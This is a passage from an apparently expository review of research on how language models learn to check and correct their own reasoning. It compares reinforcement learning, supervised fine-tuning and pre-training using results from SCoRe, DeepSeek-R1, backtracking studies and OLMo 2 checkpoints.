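The results on code are stronger evidence of correction. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model corrected 7.9% of all programs and spoiled 4.9% when it reviewed its work before SCoRe training. After training, it corrected 15.2% and spoiled 3.0%, and review raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. A model that can repair another model's errors evidently cannot always repair its own. Pair-SFT and SCoRe did about equally well at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, with success rates of 59.8% and 60.6%. But when each model reviewed its own programs, Pair-SFT lowered accuracy by 1.8 points,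 while SCoRe raised it by 12.2.

SCoRe also outperformed majority voting alone when both used the same number of solutions, which is the comparison Huang and colleagues had asked for. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions and revising each once before the vote raised it by 10.5.

One variation counts against the wider claim that rewarding right answers is enough. The model trained with RL on single attempts reached 61.8% before review, the best result of any version, but review then lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. Removing either Stage I or the progress bonus cut the gain from review roughly in half, so the design of the reward mattered as well as the use of RL.

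A later replication supports this. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) applied SCoRe to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, then confronted them with opposing arguments from other models. SCoRe improved their initial answers, but they still gave up right answers about as often as the models without SCoRe training. The paper's own RL method makes a model argue against its answer, judge whether the argument holds, and answer again. The reward covers this judgment and penalizes giving up a right answer or rejecting a valid objection. Compared with more ordinary RL, this method reduced the share of right answers given up by an average of 25 percentage points for one model and 36 for the other. Resisting another model's bad argument differs from finding one's own error, but both require judging whether an answer should change.

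### Checking that no one asked for

SCoRe prompts the model to correct its answer in a separate turn. Reasoning models instead check their work while writing a single answer. The best-known evidence that RL can produce this behaviour is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base for 10,400 steps, without any SFT. They rewarded correct answers and the use of a required format that separated the reasoning from the answer, but did not directly reward checking or correcting.

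The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. Its answers grew much longer during training and contained more verification, reflection and alternative approaches. The final DeepSeek-R1, whose training included SFT on worked examples, scored 79.8% on the same test according to Nature Asia, only slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%.

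These accuracy figures measure how well the model solved problems, not how many errors it detected or corrected. The researchers inferred self-correction partly from the text the model wrote. In one well-known example, an intermediate version was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The paper prints only parts of the solution. In those parts, the algebra before the remark is correct and the lines after it repeat the same steps, so the example shows the model reflecting on its work but not correcting an error.

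Researchers at the video company Kuaishou measured how reflection changed during training. For *SRPO* (2025), they trained Qwen2.5-32B with a variant of GRPO and counted answers containing words that indicated rechecking (such as "recheck" and "double check"), hesitation (such as "wait" and "maybe") or a change of approach (such as "another way"). Such answers were rare early in training and gradually became more frequent. The researchers interpret the increase as a developing ability to self-verify, but they did not count how often a recheck led to a correction. Their hesitation words also include "but", which has many other uses.

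The type of problem used in training affected how the model reasoned. When the Kuaishou team trained only on mathematics, the model checked its steps carefully and did some of the same checking in programming. Training only on code improved its code scores, but the model wrote little explicit reasoning.

RL does not always make rechecking more common. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports how often a small mathematics model used the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate". The model used them more often late in training on a single problem, but slightly less often when trained on about 1,200 problems. An outcome reward can favour shorter, more direct solutions if those succeed.

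It is also unclear where the habit of reflection came from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found it in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) looks for the origin of "wait" in pre-training and mid-training.

### Learning the way back from a dead end

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) give a mathematical reason why training on perfect solutions might not teach a model to recover from mistakes. They represent reasoning as a walk through a maze. From a fork, $W$ branches lead to different endpoints, only one of which is the target. Each branch has $K$ sections in a row. Each section has $L$ parallel paths across it, and a single path connects it to the next. A walker that reaches a wrong endpoint has to go back through all $K$ sections to the fork.

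The model in this maze chooses each move based only on its current position and direction. Pre-training has taught it which moves are possible, and it chooses among them with equal probability. SFT on shortest routes then makes it move forward almost every time. Those routes never contain a move back towards the fork, so SFT leaves the probabilities of such moves unchanged.

Suppose each section has five parallel paths. A walker returning from a dead end reaches the far side of a section, where five paths lead back and one leads forward, and it continues back with probability 5/6. On the near side, one path leads back and five lead forward, so the probability is only 1/6. The chance of getting back through the whole section is

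$$\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{5}{36} \approx 14\%$$

If the walker turns round at any point on the way back, its SFT carries it forward to the same dead end. It gets back through three sections about once in 370 tries, and through 15 sections about once in 7 trillion. In the paper, the expected search time is on the order of $WL^K$ steps, which grows exponentially with branch length.

With RL, the model trains on its own walks. Many of these enter wrong branches and so include moves back towards the fork. Walks that return quickly earn more reward. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep going back until it leaves the branch. The search then takes on the order of $WK$ steps. In their simulation with 15 branches of 15 sections, the expected length of a walk settled at 900 steps.

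The exponential gap depends heavily on the walker's lack of memory. If a separate program blocks moves the walker has already made, the SFT model needs on the order of $WKL$ steps, so its disadvantage shrinks to a factor of $L$. A language model can read its earlier steps, although it doesn't always use them well.

The reward also differs from DeepSeek's. Every walk in the maze eventually reaches the target, so the reward for success is always the same and only the penalty on length provides a learning signal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such penalty, and its answers became longer. It had a maximum answer length, though, which could have a similar effect because reasoning that went on too long would fail.

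### Deciding to retry and producing a better answer

A maze walker that reaches the wrong endpoint knows that it has failed. A model solving a mathematics problem has to decide whether its answer is wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, treat this decision separately from the ability to produce a right answer. In their account, a model produces an answer and then either stops or tries again. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $a$ the chance that the model accepts a right answer, and $b$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If each retry is a fresh attempt and the model may continue for as long as it likes, its final accuracy is

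$$\frac{p\,a}{1 - p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b}$$

A model whose attempts are right 20% of the time, and which always accepts right answers, has an accuracy of 20% if it never rejects a wrong one. Its accuracy rises to 33% if it rejects half of its wrong answers, and to 71% if it rejects 90% of them. Better decisions about which answers to accept can therefore more than triple accuracy without any improvement in the attempts.

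Zhao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers and tested it on numbers of other lengths. They trained one version by SFT on examples that included rechecking and retrying, and another by RL. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that each version solved.

| Digits multiplied | Before this training | SFT with rechecking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
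| 3 × 4 | 34% | 92% | 91% |
| 3 × 6 | 1% | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 8 | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| 3 × 9 | 1% | 0% | 34% |

The two methods did equally well on the easier problems, but RL did far better on long numbers. Both models nearly always accepted right answers. On the hardest problems, the RL model still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the SFT model's rejection rate fell almost to zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that RL's advantage comes mainly from better decisions.

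Their own formula suggests, however, that RL must have improved the model's attempts as well as its decisions about which answers to reject, and that on the longer numbers the better attempts mattered more. On three-digit by seven-digit problems the SFT model got 4% right, so its individual attempts cannot have been right much more often than that. If it had rejected 60% of its wrong answers, as the RL model did at its best, its accuracy would have risen only to about 9%, far short of the RL model's 72%. On three-digit by six-digit problems the same change would have closed about half the gap.

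The paper attributes the difference to how each method assigns credit. A solution with a retry contains hundreds of tokens of calculation and only a few that express the decision to try again. SFT trains the model to copy all of them, so most of the learning signal comes from the calculation. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision gets a fair share of the signal in RL, where all tokens share one advantage. They also cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which the correction rate stayed at about 4% to 6% as the share of corrective examples in the SFT data varied.

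The argument about token counts is not fully convincing, because an RL update also sums contributions from every token, and most of those tokens are still part of the calculation. A simpler difference is that SFT reinforces every retry in its examples, whether or not the model being trained needed it. RL reinforces retries that lead to a right answer and discourages those that don't, which can teach the model when retrying is worthwhile.

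### Does it have to be reinforcement learning?

One result in Wei and Kim's paper weakens the case for RL as such. They used SFT to train a fresh base model on the RL-trained model's walks, including its wrong turns and returns, and they prove that this model's search also takes on the order of $WK$ steps. In the maze, then, SFT on shortest routes failed because those routes contain no examples of going back.

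Such examples can also be produced without RL. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), for example, turns a model's failures into supervised training examples. The model is first trained on correct solutions. It then continues from various points in those solutions, while a program checks its steps and marks the branches that fail. For each failed branch, the model learns to produce a command that returns to the last good step. The updated model then explores again, so later rounds include its failures too.

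Their clearest test was a maze in which the model could see only the exits from its current position. After training on 300 examples, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 76.5% of the test mazes, compared with 3.8% after SFT on correct routes alone. When it went back, it returned to exactly the choice that had caused the failure nearly half the time. A larger model scored 82% instead of 65% on small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, and 50% instead of 29% on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks.

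Only some of these gains came from recovery. Nearly 700 Blocksworld tasks were solved only by the model trained on failures, and backtracking helped with just over 11% of them. In most of the other cases, the model must have planned better from the start. On Sudoku, extra training on failed branches made backtracking more accurate, but the models that had explored for themselves usually solved fewer puzzles afterwards.

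Beresnev and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the model on all the examples collected during exploration. In three of four comparisons on Sudoku, the copy scored 7 to 13 points lower than the model that had explored, and in the fourth the two were about equal. This supports training a model on its current mistakes rather than on any set of failures, although the two models also followed different training schedules, which could explain part of the difference.

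SCoRe provides the closest comparison of RL with imitation of the model's own output. The researchers kept Stage I but replaced RL in Stage II with STaR, which imitates only successful attempts. Accuracy after review fell from 64.4% to 58.4%, and the gain from review from 4.4 points to 2.2. STaR also used samples from the model itself, so having the model's own mistakes in the data was not enough to match RL. STaR discards unsuccessful attempts, whereas RL also learns from them, and the two refresh their samples at different rates. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered.

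Together, these results support having a model practice correcting its current mistakes more strongly than they support RL as the only way to provide that practice. Supervised training can teach recovery when a program can identify the failed branch and the right place to resume, as in a maze or a Sudoku. For most mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer but cannot identify the faulty line. RL can still use that check to reward successful recoveries, if the model already produces some.

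## The view that pre-training supplies the habits and reinforcement learning selects them

On the third view, models pick up the habit of recovering from mistakes in pre-training and mid-training, usually at a low rate, and RL then rewards the recoveries that succeed. In one version of this view, RL turns rare successes into reliable behaviour. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes this version as a prominent account of what RL does for reasoning.

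The three views lead to different predictions. If practice on its own mistakes is all a model needs, two models of equal size should both learn to correct themselves under the same RL. If correction requires retry data on the scale of pre-training, a few million tokens of examples should make little difference. On the third view, the same RL should succeed or fail depending on how the model behaved beforehand, and training on a small number of examples of a missing habit should be enough to change the outcome. Those examples would not need correct answers, because the model would learn during RL when the habit helps. RL should also make a habit rarer when it does not help.

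### Two models and one number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions on Countdown, the number game mentioned earlier. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' answers.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Typical wording |
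|---|---|---|
| Verification | checking a result along the way | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | dropping an approach that has failed | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | splitting the problem into smaller steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
| Backward chaining | working back from the target | "we need a number divisible by..." |

In one experiment, two base models with three billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, received the same RL for 250 steps, with four sampled answers per problem. Both started at a similarly low accuracy, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama's answers showed little verification or backtracking throughout.

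The difference existed before RL. Qwen's base model used all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B did. It also used them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times its size and still seldom backtracked.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, produced all these counts by reading the answers and tallying each behaviour. The counts measure reflection, not the share of errors the models corrected. They can also miss checks that a model makes without commenting on them. Late in training, for example, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked.

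### Adding the missing habit

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to teach Llama the behaviours it lacked. They instructed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use particular behaviours when solving Countdown problems, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions before starting RL, a step they call priming. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved under RL about as much as Qwen, or more.

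The researchers also tested whether priming helped Llama only by making its answers longer, which would give it more computation per problem. They primed other copies with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples. After RL these copies reached only about 30% to 35%, much like the unprimed Llama. Empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

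Another priming set contained only solutions that used the four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. After RL, Llama primed on this set did as well as Llama primed on correct solutions. That makes sense if priming only has to get the model to use the behaviours in its samples. RL then rewards the samples in which they lead to a right answer, so the priming examples do not need to be correct.

The reasoning in the examples can be wrong, but it has to be about the problem it is paired with. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* also found that, on all but one of the tasks compared, incorrect solutions prepared a model for RL about as well as correct ones. But when the researchers shuffled the examples so that each problem was paired with a different problem's solution, RL hardly improved the model.

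RL also made some habits rarer. When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, backtracking and verification grew during RL while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. The best amount of backtracking in the examples used before RL depends on the task. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* found that one backtrack per example worked best for Countdown. On ARC-1D, an easier puzzle about patterns in a row of cells, a version of Llama-3.2-3B did better with no backtracking in its examples, solving 91.5% of problems after RL compared with 85.3% with one backtrack.

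Countdown is a favourable task for studying these habits because checking an attempt only requires comparing a number with the target. A model that backtracks in Countdown therefore has almost no error detection to learn. In a long proof, a model with the habit of backtracking would still have to detect that something was wrong.

### A few million tokens of selected mathematics

Priming on Countdown solutions might teach a habit that works only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to teach such habits through continued pre-training on general mathematics. They used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, in which verification and backtracking were infrequent. A larger Qwen model sorted pages by whether they showed the four behaviours, then rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers. The result was two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and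 one with almost none of them.

After training on the rich set, Llama matched Qwen's progress under RL on Countdown. After training on the control set, it improved about as little as before. Both sets were mathematics in the same format, so extra practice in mathematics cannot explain the difference.

However, the researchers told the rewriting model to include these behaviours in the rich set and gave no such instruction for the control, so the rich set was not simply a selection of what people had written. The experiment shows that text full of checking and backtracking prepares Llama for RL, but it does not show that filtering existing web pages would be enough.

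In the retry-data experiments, Ye and colleagues used more than 4,000 times as much text, about 39 billion tokens, to teach error correction after error-free pre-training. However, they measured what a model could do without any RL. A small amount of text may make a habit appear occasionally, which is enough for RL to strengthen it, while making the habit reliable through imitation alone could take far more.

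### Models whose training data are known

Alibaba has not published Qwen's pre-training data, so nobody outside the company can trace its habits to particular text. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on public mathematics data. They mixed in up to three collections of worked solutions, each with its own recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions are short Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1's put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2's are in ordinary English. The researchers then applied RL with GSM8K problems and counted how often each format appeared in the models' answers.

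A small model that had learned all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the RL problems, which is also when its accuracy rose fastest. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end, as one would expect if RL was narrowing the range of answers.

RL did not always select the most accurate format. Before RL, one small model wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but during RL it converged on TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the model started from a similar split and was still more accurate in TinyGSM's format, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1's and its overall accuracy fell. Model size also affected the result, as a one-billion-parameter model moved towards ordinary English even though that was its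 rarest format before RL.

RL also did more than choose a format. After RL on GSM8K's school maths problems, one of the larger models improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems that were not part of its RL training.

These experiments tracked the format of answers, not self-correction. The comparison is imperfect because a model chooses a format once, at the start of an answer, but decides whether to backtrack at many points and for different reasons. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested a choice closer to backtracking, one that should depend on the problem.

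Their problems involve arithmetic with 11 numbers that are given arbitrary names. In an evaluation problem, the model receives a starting number and applies a series of operations to it. In an inversion problem, it receives the result and must find the starting number. The researchers used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or in either direction at random. They then trained the model with RL on longer problems. The table shows its accuracy on those longer problems before and after RL.

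| Strategies taught by SFT | Evaluation, before → after RL | Inversion, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that had learned both strategies learned to use each on the problems it suited, mostly within about 40 steps. Models that had learned only one strategy never found the other, and stayed near 11% on the problems the missing strategy would have solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may have grown in DeepSeek-R1 for the same reason. If backtracking suits many of the training problems, a model that learns where to use it will also use it more.

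But the backward-only model, which had only one strategy, went from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion. RL made it much better at using that strategy, but only when the RL problems were longer than those in SFT. So even in an experiment that supports the view, "selection" doesn't fully describe what RL did.

### Supplying the timing from outside

If RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, a base model should do much better once something else controls when it uses them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by steering, which means adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to a model's activations while it writes, to push it towards a certain behaviour.

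They first recorded a reasoning model's activations for each sentence it wrote and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. These categories are meant to correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then trained a vector. Adding it to the base model's activations made the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.

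The hybrid works token by token. When both models would choose the same next token, the base model generates it. When they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a category, and the system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. Another small network sets how strongly the vector is applied.

The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closed. On MATH-500, for example, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 39.1%, the reasoning model trained from it scored 58.6%, and the hybrid scored 55.2%, closing about 83% of the gap. Across four reasoning models trained by RL and three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, with steering on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. When the system chose steering categories at random, the share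 of the gap closed in the two pairs tested fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of category mattered.

The average hides a weaker result for larger models on harder problems.

| Model size | Base model, MATH-500 | Hybrid | RL-trained model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
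| 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

For the two larger models, 40% to 50% of what RL added on these problems remains unexplained. The hybrid also relies heavily on the reasoning model, which runs beside the base model at every step and supplied the output used to train the vectors. So the experiment shows that steering a base model at a few well-chosen moments can make its reasoning much better, but not that the base model could have produced all of that reasoning unaided. It also measured only how many problems the models solved, so the gain from steering towards checks or corrections is unknown.

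By contrast, the hybrids for models trained by SFT to imitate DeepSeek-R1 closed only about 8% of the gap on average, or 11% if the average includes QwQ-32B, which had SFT followed by RL. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model teaches new ways of reasoning, while RL mostly arranges existing ones, though they accept that their vectors may just capture imitation less well.

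Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in one of these imitating models. They found a direction in the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, that made its reasoning version backtrack but did not make the base model do so. This suggests that the base model already had an ingredient of the habit, but training had to connect it to the behaviour.

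The timing that RL teaches is also hard to write down as a rule. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a four-billion-parameter base model with its RL-trained version. The base model wrote "Wait" 0.3 times per answer, and the trained model wrote it 5.7 times. When the base model used the trained model's choice of token at about 4% of positions, it recovered most of the trained model's advantage. None of the fixed rules they tried for inserting words like "Wait" worked as well. Similarly, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that RL changes the ranking of tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model is uncertain.

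### Korean mathematics

Few of these experiments counted corrected errors. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, did so in Korean, in which the models they studied reason less well than in English. When asked to revise students' wrong solutions, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 68% of cases in English and 35% in Korean.

They trained three models with GRPO on Korean problems, either directly or after first adjusting about 100 early-layer neurons that were especially important for processing Korean. The training examples for this adjustment were solutions that contained an error and its correction, written first in English, then in a mixture of the two languages, and finally in Korean. In one, a student wants two and a half dozen pens, and the solution adds two dozen to one and a half dozen to get 42. It then corrects this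 misreading by multiplying 12 by 2.5 to get 30.

To measure error correction, Kim and colleagues took 100 problems that a model had got wrong on each test, gave the trained model those wrong solutions, and counted how often it corrected them. The accuracy columns show the gain from RL in percentage points.

| Model and Korean test | RL alone: accuracy | RL alone: errors corrected | Preparation, then RL: accuracy | Preparation, then RL: errors corrected |
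|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +1.1 | 4% | +4.3 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | +0.2 | 6% | +2.7 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +1.4 | 7% | +5.9 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | +0.2 | 10% | +3.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +2.7 | 2% | +4.0 | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | +3.4 | 29% | +8.7 | 68% |

These models learned very little self-correction in Korean from RL alone. After preparation, their self-correction rates were much higher in five of the six cases. Kim and colleagues attribute the exception to Qwen3-8B solving most GSM8K problems without needing correction. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the test used problems the model had got wrong.

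The researchers believe that the preparation connected Korean input to reasoning the models could already do in English. But the examples also demonstrated self-correction directly, so the models may have learned the habit from them, as Llama did from priming. Either explanation supports the idea that RL needs an existing ability to build on. The comparison leaves out models that had the preparation but no RL, so it is less clear how much RL itself added to the high correction rates. But on the students' solutions, preparation without RL raised Llama's success in Korean only from 35% to 43%, which suggests that RL contributed substantially.

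### When a habit is almost absent

The main objection to this view is that it can understate RL's role. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in a trivial sense the base model can already produce every correction. The claim that RL selects existing habits is meaningful only if the base model shows those habits often enough to matter.

Suppose a model makes a successful correction in 2% of its answers to a problem. In groups of 64 answers, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 73% of groups will contain at least one for GRPO to reinforce. If the rate is instead one in 100,000, only about one group in 1,600 will, and a user would practically never see a correction. If RL made corrections common in that model, giving pre-training most of the credit would be odd.

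*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports applying RL to a trillion-parameter base model that rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step. Its developers chose an RL method for the first stage specifically to amplify such improbable tokens. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that RL alone markedly increased verification in Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The smaller Llama's failure on Countdown may therefore be due as much to its size and a run of only 250 steps as to anything about Llama models in general.

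RL can also combine existing pieces into something the base model practically never produces. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time, then used RL to reward it for reducing a string to a target letter. Reducing the harder strings one rule at a time took more steps than the answer's length limit allowed. At the two hardest levels, the model solved none of the 32 test problems before RL, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

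Training with GRPO produced shortcuts by merging rules. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one move. Pre-training had contained no such moves. Training only on successful samples also produced shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules, because imitation copies every step of a successful answer, including bad ones. GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failed answers.

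Pre-training still mattered, because the shortcuts depended on how well it had taught the model to link single steps into longer reductions. But "selecting" poorly describes building moves that the model had never seen. Self-correction may be similar. A base model might sometimes notice errors, return to an earlier step or try another method, yet almost never do all three in the right order.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, found that RL did not teach a model that could solve single problems to chain several together unless SFT had included some short chains. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Their RL runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, while in the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues the merged rules began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations. The tasks and models also differed, but a short RL run could easily make an ability that is slow to appear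 look impossible to learn.

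## Do models correct themselves before any reinforcement learning?

If RL selects habits that a model already has, base models must correct themselves at least occasionally. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using 40 checkpoints (partly trained versions) of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and had processed between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens. All came from the first stage of pre-training, before any mid-training, SFT or RL.

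The researchers conclude that self-correction appears early in pre-training and improves steadily. Their evidence is fairly good when someone else has planted the errors and the prompt hints that something is wrong. It is much weaker for a model's own errors, and other studies suggest that a base model seldom starts checking its reasoning on its own.

### Continuing from a wrong solution

Base models seldom recheck their work, and each makes different errors, so Shah and colleagues gave each checkpoint a question with a complete but wrong solution and let it continue from there. The solution came from a source other than the model in the "situational reflection" tests and was the model's own failed attempt in the "self-reflection" tests. Both kinds of prompt ended with "Wait,".

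For the school word problems in GSM8K, the language model DeepSeek-V3 inserted the errors. It rewrote each correct solution as a short program, altered the program in one of seven ways (such as changing a starting number or leaving out a step), and turned the altered program back into prose. For the trivia questions, which test knowledge more than reasoning, the researchers supplied a misleading passage and a wrong answer.

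In one word problem, Mark needs a radiator that normally costs $400. He gets it for 80% off and pays a mechanic for three hours at $50 an hour, so he spends $80 + $150 = $230. The planted solution calculates both amounts correctly but leaves the mechanic's $150 out of the total and answers $80. Given this solution followed by "Wait,", a seven-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote that 80 was not the answer, added "I forgot to include the cost of the mechanic", and gave $230. This checkpoint had been trained on 353 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as the last checkpoint of the same size.

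Testing 40 checkpoints on six sets of tasks gave 240 pairs. The models recovered from at least one planted error in 231 pairs, and from at least one of their own errors in 154. The table also gives the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pre-training compute, where 1 would mean that accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

| Task set | Checkpoints with a success, planted errors | Checkpoints with a success, own errors | Correlation, planted errors | Correlation, own errors |
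|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed puzzles) | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| CruxEval-I (find a program's input) | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| CruxEval-O (find a program's output) | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (GSM8K with cleaner questions) | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The average correlation is 0.76 for planted errors and 0.36 for the models' own errors. These correlations measure how steadily accuracy rose, so a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy.

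### What counts as a success

Requiring only one success per pair is a lenient test. The BIG-Bench Hard set has 6,511 questions with planted errors, so a checkpoint that got one in a thousand right by luck would almost certainly pass. Seven of the set's 27 kinds of puzzle have only two possible answers, so a model that switches away from the wrong one will be right. The paper describes the 154 pairs as success in about 64% of "task attempts", but a pair can cover hundreds of attempts with only one success.

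The self-reflection sets are much smaller, at 41 to 988 questions. A model that corrects 1% of its errors would have only about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once in 41 questions, so the gap between 231 and 154 partly reflects the size of the sets. The questions are also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong. The results may therefore understate how often a model could correct more ordinary mistakes.

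Shah and colleagues count every right answer as reflection. They call the reflection "explicit" if the model acknowledges an error and "implicit" if it doesn't. But a model can ignore the faulty solution and solve the problem afresh, which becomes easier as pre-training makes it better at such problems. In its own tests with planted errors, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes self-correction, which occurred in 27% of continuations, from "silent bypass", in which a model reaches the right answer without addressing the error.

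The gains on word problems, however, do not seem to come from ignoring the error. On GSM8K with planted errors, the share of questions that models solved after acknowledging an error rose steadily with more pre-training (a correlation of 0.86), while the share they solved without mentioning an error hardly changed (0.01). DeepSeek-V3 also judged which answers acknowledged an error. Human annotators agreed with at least 95% of the acknowledgements it found, but it missed between a quarter and two fifths of all acknowledgements.

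Even when a model explicitly reflects and then gives the right answer, it may not have corrected its mistake. In one problem, a litre of a fruit drink that is two-thirds water spills before the rest is mixed with a second drink, and the task is to find how much water the mixture contains. The right answer is 15 litres. A 13-billion-parameter checkpoint had subtracted a full litre of water for the spill and answered 14.67. After "Wait,", it rejected 14.67 because it is not a whole number and rounded up to 15, so it got credit for a correction without finding its mistake. Another checkpoint of the same size did find its mistake, in a problem about how early Toby would reach the airport. It had first answered 30 minutes, which it had worked out as the time he needs to finish a book. After "Wait,", it took account of the 10-minute journey and correctly answered 20.

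When the errors were the models' own, explicit reflection increased with pre-training compute much more consistently than accuracy did, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.36. Shah and colleagues suggest that models learn to point out their errors before they learn to fix them. Another possible explanation is that the models merely learned what kind of sentence tends to follow "Wait,".

The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every solution in it was wrong, as in Li's test of error detection. The researchers did not measure the right-to-wrong rate, which is how often a model changes a correct solution to a wrong one after "Wait," is added.

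### How much the word "Wait," contributes

On GSM8K-Platinum, Shah and colleagues added either nothing, "Wait," or "Wait, I made a mistake" after a wrong solution. Accuracy rose with pre-training even when they added nothing, and in those cases the model mostly corrected the solution without mentioning an error. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" raised accuracy greatly, and "Wait," alone gave results in between.

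They found that a simple formula describes the accuracy with "Wait,":

$$e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}$$

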